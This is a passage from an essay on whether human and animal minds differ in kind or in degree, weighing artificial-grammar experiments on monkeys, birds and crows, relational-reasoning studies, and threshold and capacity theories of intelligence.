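Surprisingly, Balari and Lorenzo end the shorter article by hoping that work of this kind will support Darwin's claim that the human mind differs from the minds of the higher animals in degree and not in kind. In their later book, *Computational Phenotypes* (2012), they argue that language is the human version of a system common among animals. By the definitions used here, their theory describes differences in kind that arose gradually, which fits Darwin's account of how the human mind evolved but conflicts with his claim that it differs only in degree.

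### Four conditions for bands

The proof, the finite-memory objection and the reply to it suggest four conditions that any claim about bands of intelligence must meet:

1. A separating task exists.
2. More of the same resource does not take a system across the line.
3. Finite behaviour can give evidence of which band a system is in.
4. The tasks matter to what we call intelligence.

A test that every person passes and every crow fails does not meet the first condition, because it might show only that people have more of something. The proof about aⁿbⁿ is stronger because it covers every possible finite automaton, including those nobody has built. Anyone who proposes bands of minds needs a comparable reason to think no improved version of the simpler mind could do the task.

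The second condition requires saying exactly what the resource is. A deeper stack will never enable a pushdown automaton to recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ. A second stack will, and it gives the automaton the full power of a Turing machine, because the two stacks can act as the two halves of a tape. The line between a linear-bounded automaton and a Turing machine is weaker still, since they differ only in how much tape they can use. "A bigger brain" leaves the resource unspecified, because it could mean more of the same circuits or circuits in a new arrangement.

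The third condition is the hardest to meet in practice. An automaton with only eight states can handle aⁿbⁿ up to *n* = 3, so success on short strings is poor evidence of a supra-regular mechanism. Jäger and Rogers, whom Stabler quotes, say that experimenters must test longer strings than the learner has already seen, but that even three levels of nesting is close to the practical limit for most living subjects. Failure is also ambiguous, because a system can fail a task from a lower band just by running out of memory. Fitch and Friederici give the example of the Manhattan phone book, a finite list that a finite automaton could store but no person could memorise.

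Better evidence comes from changing the system's resources. If a person can check only short strings mentally but much longer ones with pencil and paper, using the same method, then memory probably limited them. Researchers can sometimes also inspect a machine's internals to see whether it reuses a rule or stores separate cases. None of this is proof, but scientists rarely have proof of how any mechanism would behave in every possible case.

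The hierarchy alone can't meet the fourth condition. A few lines of code can recognise aⁿbⁿ, and the eleven-bit counter can do so up to 1,023, but hardly anyone would call either intelligent. The hierarchy also leaves out much of what minds do. *Does Formal Complexity Reflect Cognitive Complexity* lists some of Chomsky's simplifying assumptions, including that whether a sentence is grammatical does not depend on its meaning and that every string is either grammatical or not. Few of the problems a crow faces when looking for food fit these assumptions.

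In *Phrase structure grammars as indicative of uniquely human thoughts*, Asoulin (2019) argues that the line between finite automata and more powerful grammars matters because of how grammars structure sentences, not which strings they can produce. In "The agent saw the man with the binoculars", either the agent or the man may have the binoculars, depending on how the words are grouped. Even if a finite automaton could produce every English sentence, he argues, it would not produce the groupings on which the sentences' meanings depend. He thinks the computations behind these groupings also make certain human thoughts possible, so a system without those computations can't have those thoughts.

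The ability to build one structure inside another matters for more than counting a's and b's, because a mind that has it can represent a plan within a plan or a belief about a belief. But this argument holds only if language and these thoughts use the same computations. It also doesn't let us infer what an animal can think from its failure to learn a pattern of sounds. If Balari and Lorenzo are right, a weaver bird could have the memory needed for knots but be unable to use it for anything it hears.

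## Which levels of the hierarchy animals can handle

Most of the evidence about where animals fall in the hierarchy comes from artificial grammar learning experiments. Researchers choose a formal language, replace its letters with sounds or shapes, and present some of its strings to an animal or a person. They then test whether the learner treats new strings that fit the pattern differently from strings that break it. Researchers usually choose (AB)ⁿ, which repeats the pair AB, as the finite-state language and AⁿBⁿ as the language above that level. AⁿBⁿ is aⁿbⁿ written with capitals because each letter stands for any of several sounds.

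Animals can't say whether a string sounds wrong, so researchers have to infer this from their behaviour. An animal used to one pattern may look towards the loudspeaker when it hears another. It may learn to respond for food after one pattern and hold back after the other. It can also produce sequences itself by touching symbols on a screen in some order. The looking test needs no training, but it shows only what the animal finds worth looking at. Training with food gives clearer results, but over thousands of trials an animal may find a trick the researchers didn't think of.

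The test strings must be new, or the animal could remember the old ones. Strings that fit the pattern should match those that don't in length, loudness and the sounds they contain. Researchers also need strings that break the pattern in different ways.

### Why a short test proves little

Suppose a researcher trains a bird to respond to AⁿBⁿ and tests it on the first four strings below. A bird that gets all four right could be using any of the four rules.

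| String | Fits AⁿBⁿ | As many As as Bs | Starts with A, ends with B | Changes once, from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AAABBB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BAAA | No | No | No | No |
| ABBBA | No | No | No | No |
| ABAB | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AABBB | No | No | Yes | Yes |

With ABAB and AABBB added, every rule except the true one gives at least one wrong answer. But a bird could combine two of the simpler rules, checking that the sounds change once and that there are as many As as Bs. This always gives the right answer, and no finite automaton can do it for every sequence, because none can compare arbitrarily large numbers. Yet it involves no nesting, because the bird never has to match a particular A with a particular B, as a reader matches "dog" with "bit" in the sentence about the mouse. And if the bird can count only to four, a finite automaton could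 do the same.

### Tamarins

In an influential early study, Fitch and Hauser (2004) tested cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. A woman recorded eight A syllables and a man recorded eight B syllables. One evening, ten tamarins heard 20 minutes of (AB)ⁿ strings and another ten heard AⁿBⁿ strings, with *n* always 2 or 3. The next morning, each tamarin heard eight new strings, four from each pattern. Observers who didn't know which string was playing judged from video whether the animal looked towards the loudspeaker.

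| | Tamarins' looks at strings that broke the pattern | Tamarins' looks at strings that fitted it | Students' correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (AB)ⁿ | 72% | 34% | 93% |
| AⁿBⁿ | 29% | 31% | 85% |

The students had listened to the strings for less than three minutes. Fitch and Hauser concluded that tamarins have a "specific and fundamental computational limitation" on recognising or remembering hierarchically organised sounds without training.

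The students' scores are weaker evidence than they look. Every string that broke the AⁿBⁿ pattern was an alternating one, such as ABAB, so a student only had to notice whether the voice changed once or more than once. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (Liao, Brecht and colleagues, 2022) cites a later experiment in which people who heard the same syllables did better on longer strings. If those people had been matching nested pairs, longer strings should have been harder.

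This also undermines the conclusion about tamarins. A small finite automaton can tell AABB and AAABBB from ABAB and ABABAB, so a limit to finite-state patterns would not explain an animal's failure to do so. The tamarins that had heard (AB)ⁿ did tell them apart. Perhaps a voice that changes with every syllable doesn't interest tamarins much, whatever they heard the night before. Fitch and Hauser report failures in two similar experiments, but they warn against broad conclusions until researchers have tried other methods and species. They suggest that songbirds might do better.

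### Starlings

Two years later, Gentner, Fenn and colleagues reported that European starlings could learn AⁿBⁿ (*Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, 2006). The researchers used eight rattles and eight warbles from one male's song as the A and B sounds. They trained eleven birds to respond to one pattern, either AABB or ABAB, and to hold back after the other. Nine learned to do this, but they took between 9,400 and 56,200 trials.

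The researchers tested four of these birds further. From the first session, the birds did well above chance on new AABB and ABAB strings. They also coped with strings of six and eight sounds, although they had trained only on strings of four. To find out whether the birds had merely learned "some As, then some Bs", the researchers played them ABBB, AAAB, AABBB and AAABB. The birds responded to these differently from strings with equal numbers of As and Bs, though the paper does not list AABBB among the patterns they treated differently from AAABBB. Their responses to other strings, such as ABBA and AAAA, were evidence against rules based only on the first two or last two sounds. The researchers rewarded responses to the new strings at random, so the birds couldn't learn the right answers during the tests.

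This is a much stronger experiment than the one on tamarins, and it includes the sorts of string that a short test leaves out. But no rattle was paired with a particular warble, so a bird that could count to four would not need to nest anything. Gentner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrived finite-state rule might explain the results, and that the same is true of experiments on people. They suggest that it may be more useful to treat differences between species as quantitative, such as differences in memory capacity. That would fit the gradation claim, but their results don't favour it over bands, since starlings and people could belong to the same higher band.

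### Zebra finches and fading memories

Van Heijningen and colleagues (2009) trained eight zebra finches to distinguish the same two patterns. The birds succeeded, even with new examples of the same types of sound. But when the patterns were made from unfamiliar types of sound, seven of the eight failed, so they had apparently learned about those types of sound rather than an abstract pattern. The eighth must have learned something more abstract, but further tests suggested that it too was using a simpler rule than nesting. Gentner and colleagues did not test their starlings on unfamiliar types of sound, since all their strings used the same rattles and warbles.

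*Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) discusses a later experiment by van Heijningen's group in which zebra finches learned to respond to ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. A bird that had learned the rule "the first and last sounds are the same" should have responded to ABBA and BAAB. The finches mostly ignored those strings and responded to ABAB and BABA.

Lind and Jon-And explain this by a simple form of memory. They propose that each sound leaves a trace that fades within seconds or minutes, and that an animal stores a sequence only as a set of stronger and weaker traces. The most recent sounds therefore affect its response most. ABBA ends in BBA, which the finches had learned to ignore, while ABAB ends in BAB, which they had learned to respond to. They report that an analysis of more than 100 experiments supports this model.

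They also suggest why evolution might have favoured such a crude memory. An animal that distinguishes ten sounds and responds only to the latest one has ten situations to learn about. If it tracks the exact order of the last four, it has 10,000. Most of those sequences may never occur, but the number of possibilities still grows very quickly with each extra sound the animal remembers.

An automaton with five states can check whether the first and last of two possible sounds are the same, so the finches' difficulty has nothing to do with the difference between finite automata and more powerful machines. If Lind and Jon-And are right, many animals have trouble with exact order even at the bottom of the hierarchy, which might explain failures on AⁿBⁿ. Fading traces could also explain some apparent successes. A starling might respond differently to AAABB and AAABBB without counting, because the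 last A is more recent in the first string.

### Macaques that reverse a sequence

Jiang and colleagues (2018) trained macaques to watch a series of places light up on a screen and then touch them in reverse order. Reversing sequences of arbitrary length requires at least a stack. The monkeys succeeded with new sequences, including some longer than those they had trained on. They needed extensive training, whereas preschool children learned the task much faster.

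A monkey might also use a fading memory here, reversing the sequence by always touching the place with the strongest remaining trace. But a memory that always returns the most recent remaining item works like a stack, so this could be how a brain implements one, presumably with a limited depth, like people's memory for nested clauses. The macaques are the best evidence so far that an animal can handle a supra-regular pattern, because they applied what they had learned to longer sequences.

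### Nested brackets

Ferrigno and colleagues (2020) designed a test in which the items do belong in pairs. People and rhesus monkeys learned to touch coloured brackets, shown in random positions on a touchscreen, in the orders { ( ) } and { [ ] }. The researchers then showed them ( ) and [ ] together for the first time. A subject that has learned to nest pairs should produce ( [ ] ) or [ ( ) ]. A subject that has learned only that opening brackets come before closing ones should produce crossed orders such as ( [ ) ] just as often.

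Adults nested the brackets in 60 to 90 per cent of trials, according to Live Science's *Crows outthink monkeys, can grasp recursive patterns*. Children nested them less consistently. At first, the monkeys produced nested and crossed orders about equally often. They favoured nested orders only after further training on other brackets.

Liao and colleagues gave the same test to two carrion crows. The crows received food for any order on the test trials, so the rewards couldn't teach them to nest. Over 212 trials, they produced:

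| Order | Example | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | ( [ ] ) | 80 |
| Crossed | ( [ ) ] | 38 |
| Side by side | [ ] | 17 |
| Other | ) ( [ ] | 77 |

Pecking at random would produce a nested order one time in twelve, or about 18 times in 212 trials. The crows nested the brackets about as often as children aged three and four, and more often than the monkeys did before their further training. Liao and colleagues accept that two birds can't show what crows generally do, but consider the two proof that a crow can have this ability.

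Rey and Fagot (2023) replied that simple associations could explain the result. As Lind and Jon-And relate, their explanation relies on the border that the researchers had drawn around every closing bracket. Scientific American notes that the monkeys' brackets had the same border. Rey and Fagot's explanation has three steps:

1. Bordered symbols always came in the second half of the training lists, so the crow has learned not to start with them. It pecks the two opening brackets first, say ( and then [.
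2. In training, ] always came straight after [, so the crow pecks ] next.
3. The crow has learned not to peck a symbol twice, which leaves only ).

The crow produces ( [ ] ) by following only a link between neighbouring symbols and a habit of leaving bordered symbols until later.

Liao and colleagues had anticipated such an objection and also tested the crows with three pairs. In one training list the pairs were, from the outside in, purple, pink and orange, and in the other they were blue, green and yellow. Some test lists combined two pairs from the same position, such as purple and blue, with one other pair, such as pink. None of those opening brackets had led straight to its partner in training, so the second step of Rey and Fagot's explanation would not work. The crows still nested 31 per cent of the lists that contained two pairs from the same position, compared with less than 1 per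 cent expected from random pecking. Lind and Jon-And reply only that the same explanation probably applies, which does not address this result.

Another simple rule could explain that figure. Suppose a crow remembers only how early or late each bracket came in training. With one outer, one middle and one inner pair, it can nest them correctly every time. With two outer pairs, it has to guess which opening bracket to peck first and which closing bracket to peck last, so it will nest them correctly half the time. The crows nested 65 per cent of the lists with one pair from each position. If they made other mistakes equally often on both types of list, the rule predicts about 32 per cent for the rest, almost exactly what they achieved. Liao and colleagues report that a simple model based on position did not fit the responses of the two birds, so this rule may not be the full explanation. But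 the success rate alone does not show that the crows understood nesting.

Liao and colleagues trained the crows on three pairs before testing them with three. Training them on two and testing them with three would have better tested whether they had learned a rule that covers any depth, but the researchers decided against it because even children struggle to extend a nesting rule to deeper cases. The crow results are therefore weaker evidence than the macaque results about how the animals would handle longer sequences. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Noam Chomsky was not convinced by the evidence for nesting in either monkeys or crows.

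### Asoulin's argument about thought

Asoulin uses experiments like these to argue that some thoughts are available only to people. His argument, in outline, is:

1. Animals cannot process phrase structure grammars, by which he means all grammars above the finite-state level.
2. The computations that these grammars require are the same ones that a certain class of human thoughts requires.
3. Therefore animals cannot have those thoughts.

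The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Asoulin does not say that animals have no thoughts, or that people are superior to them.

He supports the first premise with experiments in which animals failed. Besides the tamarins, he cites pigeons and keas that could not learn mirror patterns such as abba, and starlings that could not tell symmetrical patterns of dots from asymmetrical ones. He reasons that if animals keep failing at patterns that need a certain computation, the best explanation is that they can't perform that computation. He accepts that later experiments could prove him wrong about animals.

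Some experiments had already cast doubt on the first premise, that animals can't process phrase structure grammars. Asoulin does not discuss Gentner and colleagues' starlings, and a year before his article came out, Jiang and colleagues' macaques had reversed sequences longer than those in their training. Later work on monkeys and crows adds to the doubt, though simpler rules might explain the results. The failures of the tamarins and zebra finches are also hard to interpret, since these animals had trouble with tasks that a finite automaton could do. The evidence does not yet show that animals can process phrase structure grammars, but this doesn't establish that they can't.

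If more training gives macaques the same capacity for such patterns that people have, the difference in learning speed is one of degree. Asoulin could still make the weaker claim that only people learn these patterns quickly and spontaneously, but that would not support the conclusion that a whole class of thoughts is closed to macaques.

To support the second premise, Asoulin borrows an example from the linguist Wolfram Hinzen. Thinking of a glass, then of containing, and then of water is not the same as thinking that the glass contains water. The complete thought relates its parts in a definite way, which Asoulin argues only the computations behind sentences can do. He also cites experiments in which children were better at acting out an event, such as a boy chasing a dog, when they had heard someone describe it. But something can aid thought without being necessary for it, just as a pencil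 helps most people multiply large numbers even though some can do it without one.

The two premises also concern different abilities. The second is about how a mind groups the parts of a thought, but AⁿBⁿ tests only whether an animal accepts the right strings. An animal could pass by counting, without grouping anything. The strings also contain nothing like a noun or a verb. Levelt (2019) similarly objects that experiments using patterns such as xyx ignore the categories that the grammar of a real language depends on.

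Other evidence suggests that nested thought can be separate from language. *Symbols and mental programs*, by Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues, proposes that people have several internal "languages of thought", for domains such as mathematics, music and shape. Each can nest one structure inside another, but they use brain circuits separate from the classical language areas. Neuropsychologists have also described men with severe damage to the language areas who had great difficulty with grammar but could still do sums with brackets. Their case shows that a person can keep such abilities after losing much of their grammar. It doesn't show that a mind could develop them without language, because these men had learned arithmetic while their language was intact.

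Asoulin replies that his argument would hold even if nothing in these computations were special to language, because the hierarchy measures the complexity of patterns in any medium, including pictures and sounds. But he grants that some animals may have more powerful abilities in other domains. That allows for cases like the weaver bird, which might have the computations for tying knots but not for recognising sounds.

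His conclusion could still be true. Dehaene also thinks that only people have nested, tree-like mental representations, and that animals may represent sequences abstractly but without such trees. Dehaene's view allows for nested thought outside the language system, but it requires that animals lack such trees in every domain. Experiments with strings of sounds and brackets cannot establish that on their own.

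## Whether human intelligence differs in kind from that of other animals

Even if experiments showed that only people can nest one structure inside another, it would still be unclear how much of human intelligence depends on that ability. Some researchers think this ability alone separates people from other animals. Others look for a broader ability, or for a threshold that only human minds have crossed.

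### Recursion as the one new mechanism

In *The Faculty of Language* (2002), Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch divided the language faculty into a broad part and a narrow part. The broad part includes everything people use for language, such as hearing, vocal control and the concepts that words express. They argued that animals share much of the broad part, and that our system of concepts differs from theirs in "quantity rather than kind". The narrow part is whatever belongs only to people and only to language. They suggested that it contains only recursion, the ability to apply a rule to its own results.

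For example, anyone who can put "It is raining" inside "Mary thinks that it is raining" can put the result inside "John doubts that Mary thinks that it is raining", and so on. As with Choi's lookup tables, lengthening a list of sentences would never produce the rule that allows this. Recursion is therefore the sort of ability that could mark a difference in kind. The proposal combines one such difference with many differences of degree.

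Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, object that people struggle with nested sentences like the one about the mouse, the cat and the dog. They add that some languages never put one sentence inside another, and that everyday speech may use little recursion. These facts limit how much recursion can explain, but they don't show that people lack it. The difficulty may come from limited memory, which Stabler distinguishes from a speaker's grammar, and a speaker of a language without nested sentences might have no trouble learning one that has them.

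Later versions of the proposal define recursion more broadly, as joining any two elements into a unit that can join with something else. Most theories hold that in "Wendy ate marshmallows", "ate" and "marshmallows" form a unit, which then joins with "Wendy". By this definition, even a three-word sentence uses recursion. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that this assumes speakers build simple sentences by joining elements in pairs, which is part of what the theory has to show. They also argue that a small change that made recursion possible would leave many properties of language unexplained.

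A mechanism that explains grammar may not explain why people also stand out from other animals in mathematics, tool use and social reasoning.

### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue for a broader difference, which is that only people can reason systematically about higher-order relations, meaning relations between relations. Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Both pairs consist of an animal and its home, even though birds don't look like dogs and nests don't look like doghouses.

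Relational matching is one test that seems to require this ability. An animal sees a sample pair and has to choose which of two other pairs matches it. If the sample is AA, the right answer is BB, not CD. If it is EF, the right answer is GH, not JJ. The right pair shares no items with the sample, so the animal can't match them item by item. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed with larger sets.

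Penn and colleagues think animals can pass without any idea of sameness. They could estimate how varied the sample looks and choose the set that looks about equally varied. Researchers measure this variety by entropy, which is the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*) over the types of item in a set, where *p* is the proportion of items of each type:

| Set | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 |
| 16 different icons | 4 |
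| 2 identical icons | 0 |
| 2 different icons | 1 |

An animal that relies on variety should therefore find small sets harder, but only when the items differ. Fagot and colleagues tested this in 2001 with two baboons and two people, who had all learned the task with sets of 16 icons. When they reduced the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well if the two icons were identical, but performed at chance if they were different.

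Another experiment suggests that baboons don't carry the idea of sameness from one task to another. The baboons had already learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food, but they still needed an average of 14,576 more trials to learn to treat two foods, or two non-foods, as "the same".

The best evidence that an animal can understand analogies comes from a chimpanzee called Sarah. In 1981 researchers reported that she judged a padlock and key to be related in the same way as a tin can and tin opener. Nobody has replicated this result. In later tests with geometric shapes, researchers found that she was counting how many features changed within each pair. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading, because both involved two changes.

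Penn and colleagues accept that animals do more than react to stimuli. A monkey, in their view, can represent one animal dominating another, and probably also the reverse. But they think only people represent a role separately from whatever fills it. For instance, people can think about tools in general, although no set of visible features is common to all tools.

### Is variety enough to explain the animals?

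In one of the replies published with the article, Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming pointed to a result that the variety explanation doesn't easily account for. Rhesus monkeys learned to tell pairs of identical items from pairs of different ones and, unlike the baboons, did equally well with both. But they never did better than chance at relational matching, even over thousands of trials. If both tasks only require an estimate of variety, monkeys that can do one should be able to do the other.

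In their response, Penn and colleagues say that an animal could sort pairs by whether their entropy is above or below some level, so success at sorting isn't evidence of reasoning about roles. That is correct, but it doesn't explain the monkeys' failure at matching. They may fail because comparing three pairs takes more memory than judging one. If so, at least part of the difference between monkeys and chimpanzees is a matter of degree.

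The psychologists Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie agree that relational reasoning is central to human thought, but think that language makes it possible. In one study of five chimpanzees, only the four with earlier training in symbols passed the matching test. Three-year-old children choose at random in a similar test, but do much better if the experimenter names the relation, even with a made-up word. Gentner and Christie conclude that the difference between people and other animals is a matter of degree and becomes large through learning. Five chimpanzees are too few to establish this, but their results and the children's suggest that comparing human adults with untrained animals exaggerates whatever difference exists at birth.

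Louis Herman and colleagues describe a dolphin, Akeakamai, that learned a language of gestures. The order of two object signs indicated which object to take to which. She also correctly carried out longer instructions, which gave the objects' locations as well, the first time she saw them. This is good evidence that she could assign objects to roles. But the roles were always parts of a physical action, so the evidence doesn't show that she could compare one relation with another.

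Other critics accept the difference but say that Penn and colleagues have only renamed it. The linguist Derek Bickerton compares their theory to the joke in Molière that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive property". Penn and colleagues do offer a computer model, LISA, which adds a system for linking roles with their fillers to a simpler form of memory. The model shows that a neural network can do this sort of reasoning, but it doesn't explain why only human brains would have acquired the extra system.

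### A gap or a difference in kind?

Penn and colleagues say in a note that all biological differences are "ultimately a matter of degree". They use "discontinuity" to mean a large gap between what people can do and what any other living species can do. They accept that there would be no gap if every organism that ever lived were still alive. Thomas Suddendorf similarly argues in his reply that the gap would have been much smaller only 40,000 years ago, because we then shared the planet with Neanderthals and other human relatives.

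Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that human and animal minds differ in kind, but they also say that minds differ in how closely they approximate a system of symbols. Edward Wasserman asks whether they can hold both views, since the second describes a difference of degree. A gap that exists only because the intermediate cases died out is not a difference in kind, any more than the gap in weight between house cats and tigers is.

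But their evidence supports a stronger claim than their definition does. If an animal can compare sets only by how varied they look, it will never learn what a padlock has in common with a tin can by judging variety more accurately. That would be a difference in kind whether or not Neanderthals had partly developed the ability to see such similarities. The evidence that animals are limited in this way is good for baboons but weaker for chimpanzees, which have passed tests using pairs of items.

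### Critical mass

A threshold could also produce a large gap between human and animal intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing compared minds to atomic piles, an early type of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is above a critical size, the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, but that in a few minds one idea can lead to a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him definitely below critical size.

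If each idea leads on average to *r* others, and *r* is less than 1, a single idea eventually produces an average total of 1/(1 − *r*) ideas, counting itself. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite. Two minds could therefore differ only slightly in *r* and still produce very different numbers of ideas.

This still isn't a difference in kind by the definition used here, because adding more of the same fuel to a small pile makes it critical. Turing also put most people below the threshold, so it doesn't separate people from animals.

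### Universal computation as the threshold

A later version of the threshold argument, which comes up in debates about AI, ties general intelligence to universal computation. General intelligence is the ability to handle problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To handle any unfamiliar problem, a system must be able to build a model of any situation, which takes universal computation.
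2. It must also have a way of planning that works with whatever model it builds, without practice.
3. Universal computation is all or nothing.
4. Therefore general intelligence is all or nothing.

Supporters illustrate the second premise with noughts and crosses. Suppose you forgot the game, and somebody then told you the rules and gave you an hour to think before you played an opponent who moves at random. You would probably win easily. You might play practice games in your head, but you could also see from the rules alone that the centre square is useful. When an animal finds a new fruit, by contrast, it learns what the fruit is and whether it is good to eat at the same time, by tasting it. Supporters say that a new concept would be useless to an animal that couldn't plan with it, and that such flexible planning would be of little use to an animal that never formed new concepts.

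The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Winning a lottery requires a ticket, which a person either has or doesn't have, but prizes vary in size. General intelligence could likewise require universal computation and still vary by degree among systems that have it.

Supporters can reply that a system either can plan with a model or cannot. But in principle that ability is easy to build. Given the rules, a short program can play any game like noughts and crosses perfectly by working through every possible sequence of moves. For chess this would take far longer than the age of the universe. The person in the example can find good moves without checking every sequence, and that ability comes in degrees.

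Critics make a related point about computers, which did not become generally intelligent when they passed the threshold of universal computation decades ago. Supporters answer that universality is only one of the two requirements. But programmers have also combined computers with many planning algorithms. AIXI, the theoretical agent from Legg and Hutter's work, plans using every computable model. The critics see no sign that practical approximations of it gained much from this generality. They think most progress comes from accumulating useful concepts and methods for particular problems.

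They also suggest that language and culture, rather than a new way of planning, could explain the gap between people and other animals. Nobody can tell a crow the rules of noughts and crosses, so its failure to learn the game that way is not evidence about how it plans. People can also use concepts that others worked out over thousands of years.

Supporters reply that culture itself depends on the threshold ability, because other people's concepts are no use to a mind that can't plan with them. They ask why, if ordinary animal abilities were enough, many more species haven't developed at least the sort of culture early humans had.

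To apply Turing's comparison, suppose that each invention leads on average to 0.9 further inventions in one species and 1.1 in another. In the first species, a new idea leads to about ten inventions in all before the process stops, while in the second, inventions can keep accumulating. The two species might differ only slightly in memory, sociability or how long the young stay with their parents. The rarity of rich culture is therefore some evidence of a threshold, but small differences of degree could be enough to cross it.

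### More capacity, new abilities

Cantlon and Piantadosi develop this possibility into a theory of how human intelligence evolved. They argue that people have a greater capacity for processing information than other animals, which they define as how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. On their account, genetic changes increased this capacity in memory, attention and learning together, mainly by increasing neuron density in the cortex. They note that crows and their relatives have neural densities similar to those of monkeys, which could explain why they do about as well as monkeys on many tests.

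The theory's main idea is that some patterns appear only in sequences above a certain length. A learner that can hold only AB or ABA in memory cannot notice that AB repeats, because seeing the repetition requires holding at least ABAB. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts, and someone who can hold only three can't compare the two pairs.

Cantlon and Piantadosi illustrate this with a computer model that looks for the shortest rule that would produce a given sequence. For abbabbabb, it might find "repeat abb three times". This rule takes less memory than the sequence and can be used to predict how the sequence might continue. For very short sequences, however, the model generally finds no rule shorter than the sequence, so a learner can only memorise them. Rules become worthwhile once the learner can remember more than four or five items. A small increase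 in memory can therefore enable a learner that could only memorise to generalise.

But the model starts with operations for repeating, reversing and pairing items, and for recursion. It shows that these operations are of little use without enough memory, not that more memory would create them. Penn and colleagues, and proponents of the recursion hypothesis, question whether other animals have such operations.

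Cantlon and Piantadosi also rely on a theorem about the Chomsky hierarchy. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log log *n*, where *n* is the length of its input, it can recognise only regular languages, the lowest class. They take this as proof that a small increase in memory can produce an ability of a different kind.

The theorem doesn't help them much. For an input of a million symbols, log log *n* is only about 4.3 in base 2, and any animal's brain can store far more than four bits. More importantly, the theorem concerns how memory grows as inputs get longer, not how much memory a machine has. It therefore doesn't show that a larger fixed memory could take a machine out of the lowest class, and the proof about aⁿbⁿ shows that it couldn't.

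### The evidence for capacity

The theory predicts that other species will have some success at supposedly human tasks, and that people will do better even at very simple ones. The second prediction holds up well in the studies that Cantlon and Piantadosi collect:

| Task | People | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to pick the odd object out of three, with 90% accuracy | 203 trials at ages 3 to 5; 96 at age 6 | Chimpanzees 2,208 trials; monkeys 3,508 |
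| Learning to recognise pictures | Over 2,500 in about five hours | Baboons 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years |
| Learning to tell sequences apart, with 90% accuracy | 30 trials | Macaques 400 trials |
| Tapping a series of locations in order | Above chance with up to six | Baboons consistently above chance only with three or four |

Language training provides evidence for the first prediction. Researchers taught a child and a bonobo of the same age to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand spoken English. Over nine months, the average length of the child's utterances rose from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. But the bonobo understood longer sentences than it produced, and could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". It had particular trouble with requests that listed several things,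 such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". This looks more like limited memory than a complete lack of grammar.

The differences in learning speed are harder to interpret. Noticing that two of three objects are the same helps in picking the odd one out. Children may learn this faster because they have a better grasp of sameness, as Penn and colleagues would expect, or because they know the word "different". Faster learning could then be a result of a special human ability rather than its cause.

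The type of memory may matter as well as the amount. If Lind and Jon-And are right that many animals store a sequence only as a set of stronger and weaker traces, more traces might not give them an exact record of the sequence's order.

### What would count against the theory

The most direct test would compare an animal and a child who can hold the same number of items in memory. If only the child learned rules that require holding no more items than that, memory capacity alone would not explain the difference.

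One experiment raises this problem. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could remember the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people could. With six numerals, they scored 65 per cent and people scored 80 per cent. Six is more than the four or five items at which rules become useful in the computer model, but chimpanzees don't learn human grammar.

Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that chimpanzees usually do much worse than people on memory tasks. In a game where players turn over cards to find pairs, chimpanzees keep track of fewer than four cards, while people manage twelve. So whether chimpanzees have enough memory for rules depends on the test. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure and may vary with the material. Researchers therefore need to measure it separately from the ability they want to explain, because if they infer that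 an animal lacked capacity just because it failed, no failure could count against the theory.

In studies where adults have to remember something else while drawing analogies, they rely less on relations and more on the objects themselves. This supports the claim that relational reasoning needs working memory, but it doesn't show that working memory is sufficient, so an animal given more of it might still be unable to reason about relations.

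### Does capacity refute the kind view or explain it?

Cantlon and Piantadosi write that "differences in degree yield differences in kind", but also call their theory one of strict continuity. These claims are compatible if a difference in kind just means that people can do things no other living animal can. The theory would then explain how that difference arose.

If the theory were right, however, the kind view would be false by the definition used here. Apes would gain the abilities they lack if they had more of what they already have, just as Turing's small pile would become critical with more fuel.

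A third possibility is that extra neurons mattered because they let the brain form a new arrangement, such as a memory that keeps roles separate from their fillers. Penn and colleagues think a larger brain alone was probably not enough, because this separation was hard to achieve even in LISA. If they are right, growing capacity would help explain how a difference in kind evolved, much as cooling explains how water becomes ice.

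Comparisons between species don't yet favour either account, because an animal with less capacity may also lack the arrangement. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by giving apes relational problems small enough for their memory. The experiment with symbol-trained chimpanzees comes closest to such a test, since a single token could stand for the relation between the two items in a pair. The chimpanzees passed, which fits the capacity theory, but they might have done so just by judging how varied each pair looked.

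## Levels of intelligence based on architecture and learning

If human thought depends on a new arrangement of the brain and not just on more neurons, evolution may have produced other new arrangements much earlier. Several writers have ordered such changes into levels, each with a new way of learning or a new design. These levels aren't based on grammars, but the same four conditions apply: some task must separate one level from the next, more of the same resource must not be enough to move a system up a level, finite behaviour must provide evidence of a system's level, and the tasks must matter to intelligence.

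### Dennett's four creatures

The best-known ladder comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, calls it the Tower of Generate-and-Test, because each floor adds a way of producing options and discarding the bad ones. Suppose a bush with poisonous red berries spreads into a valley. The four types of creature deal with it differently:

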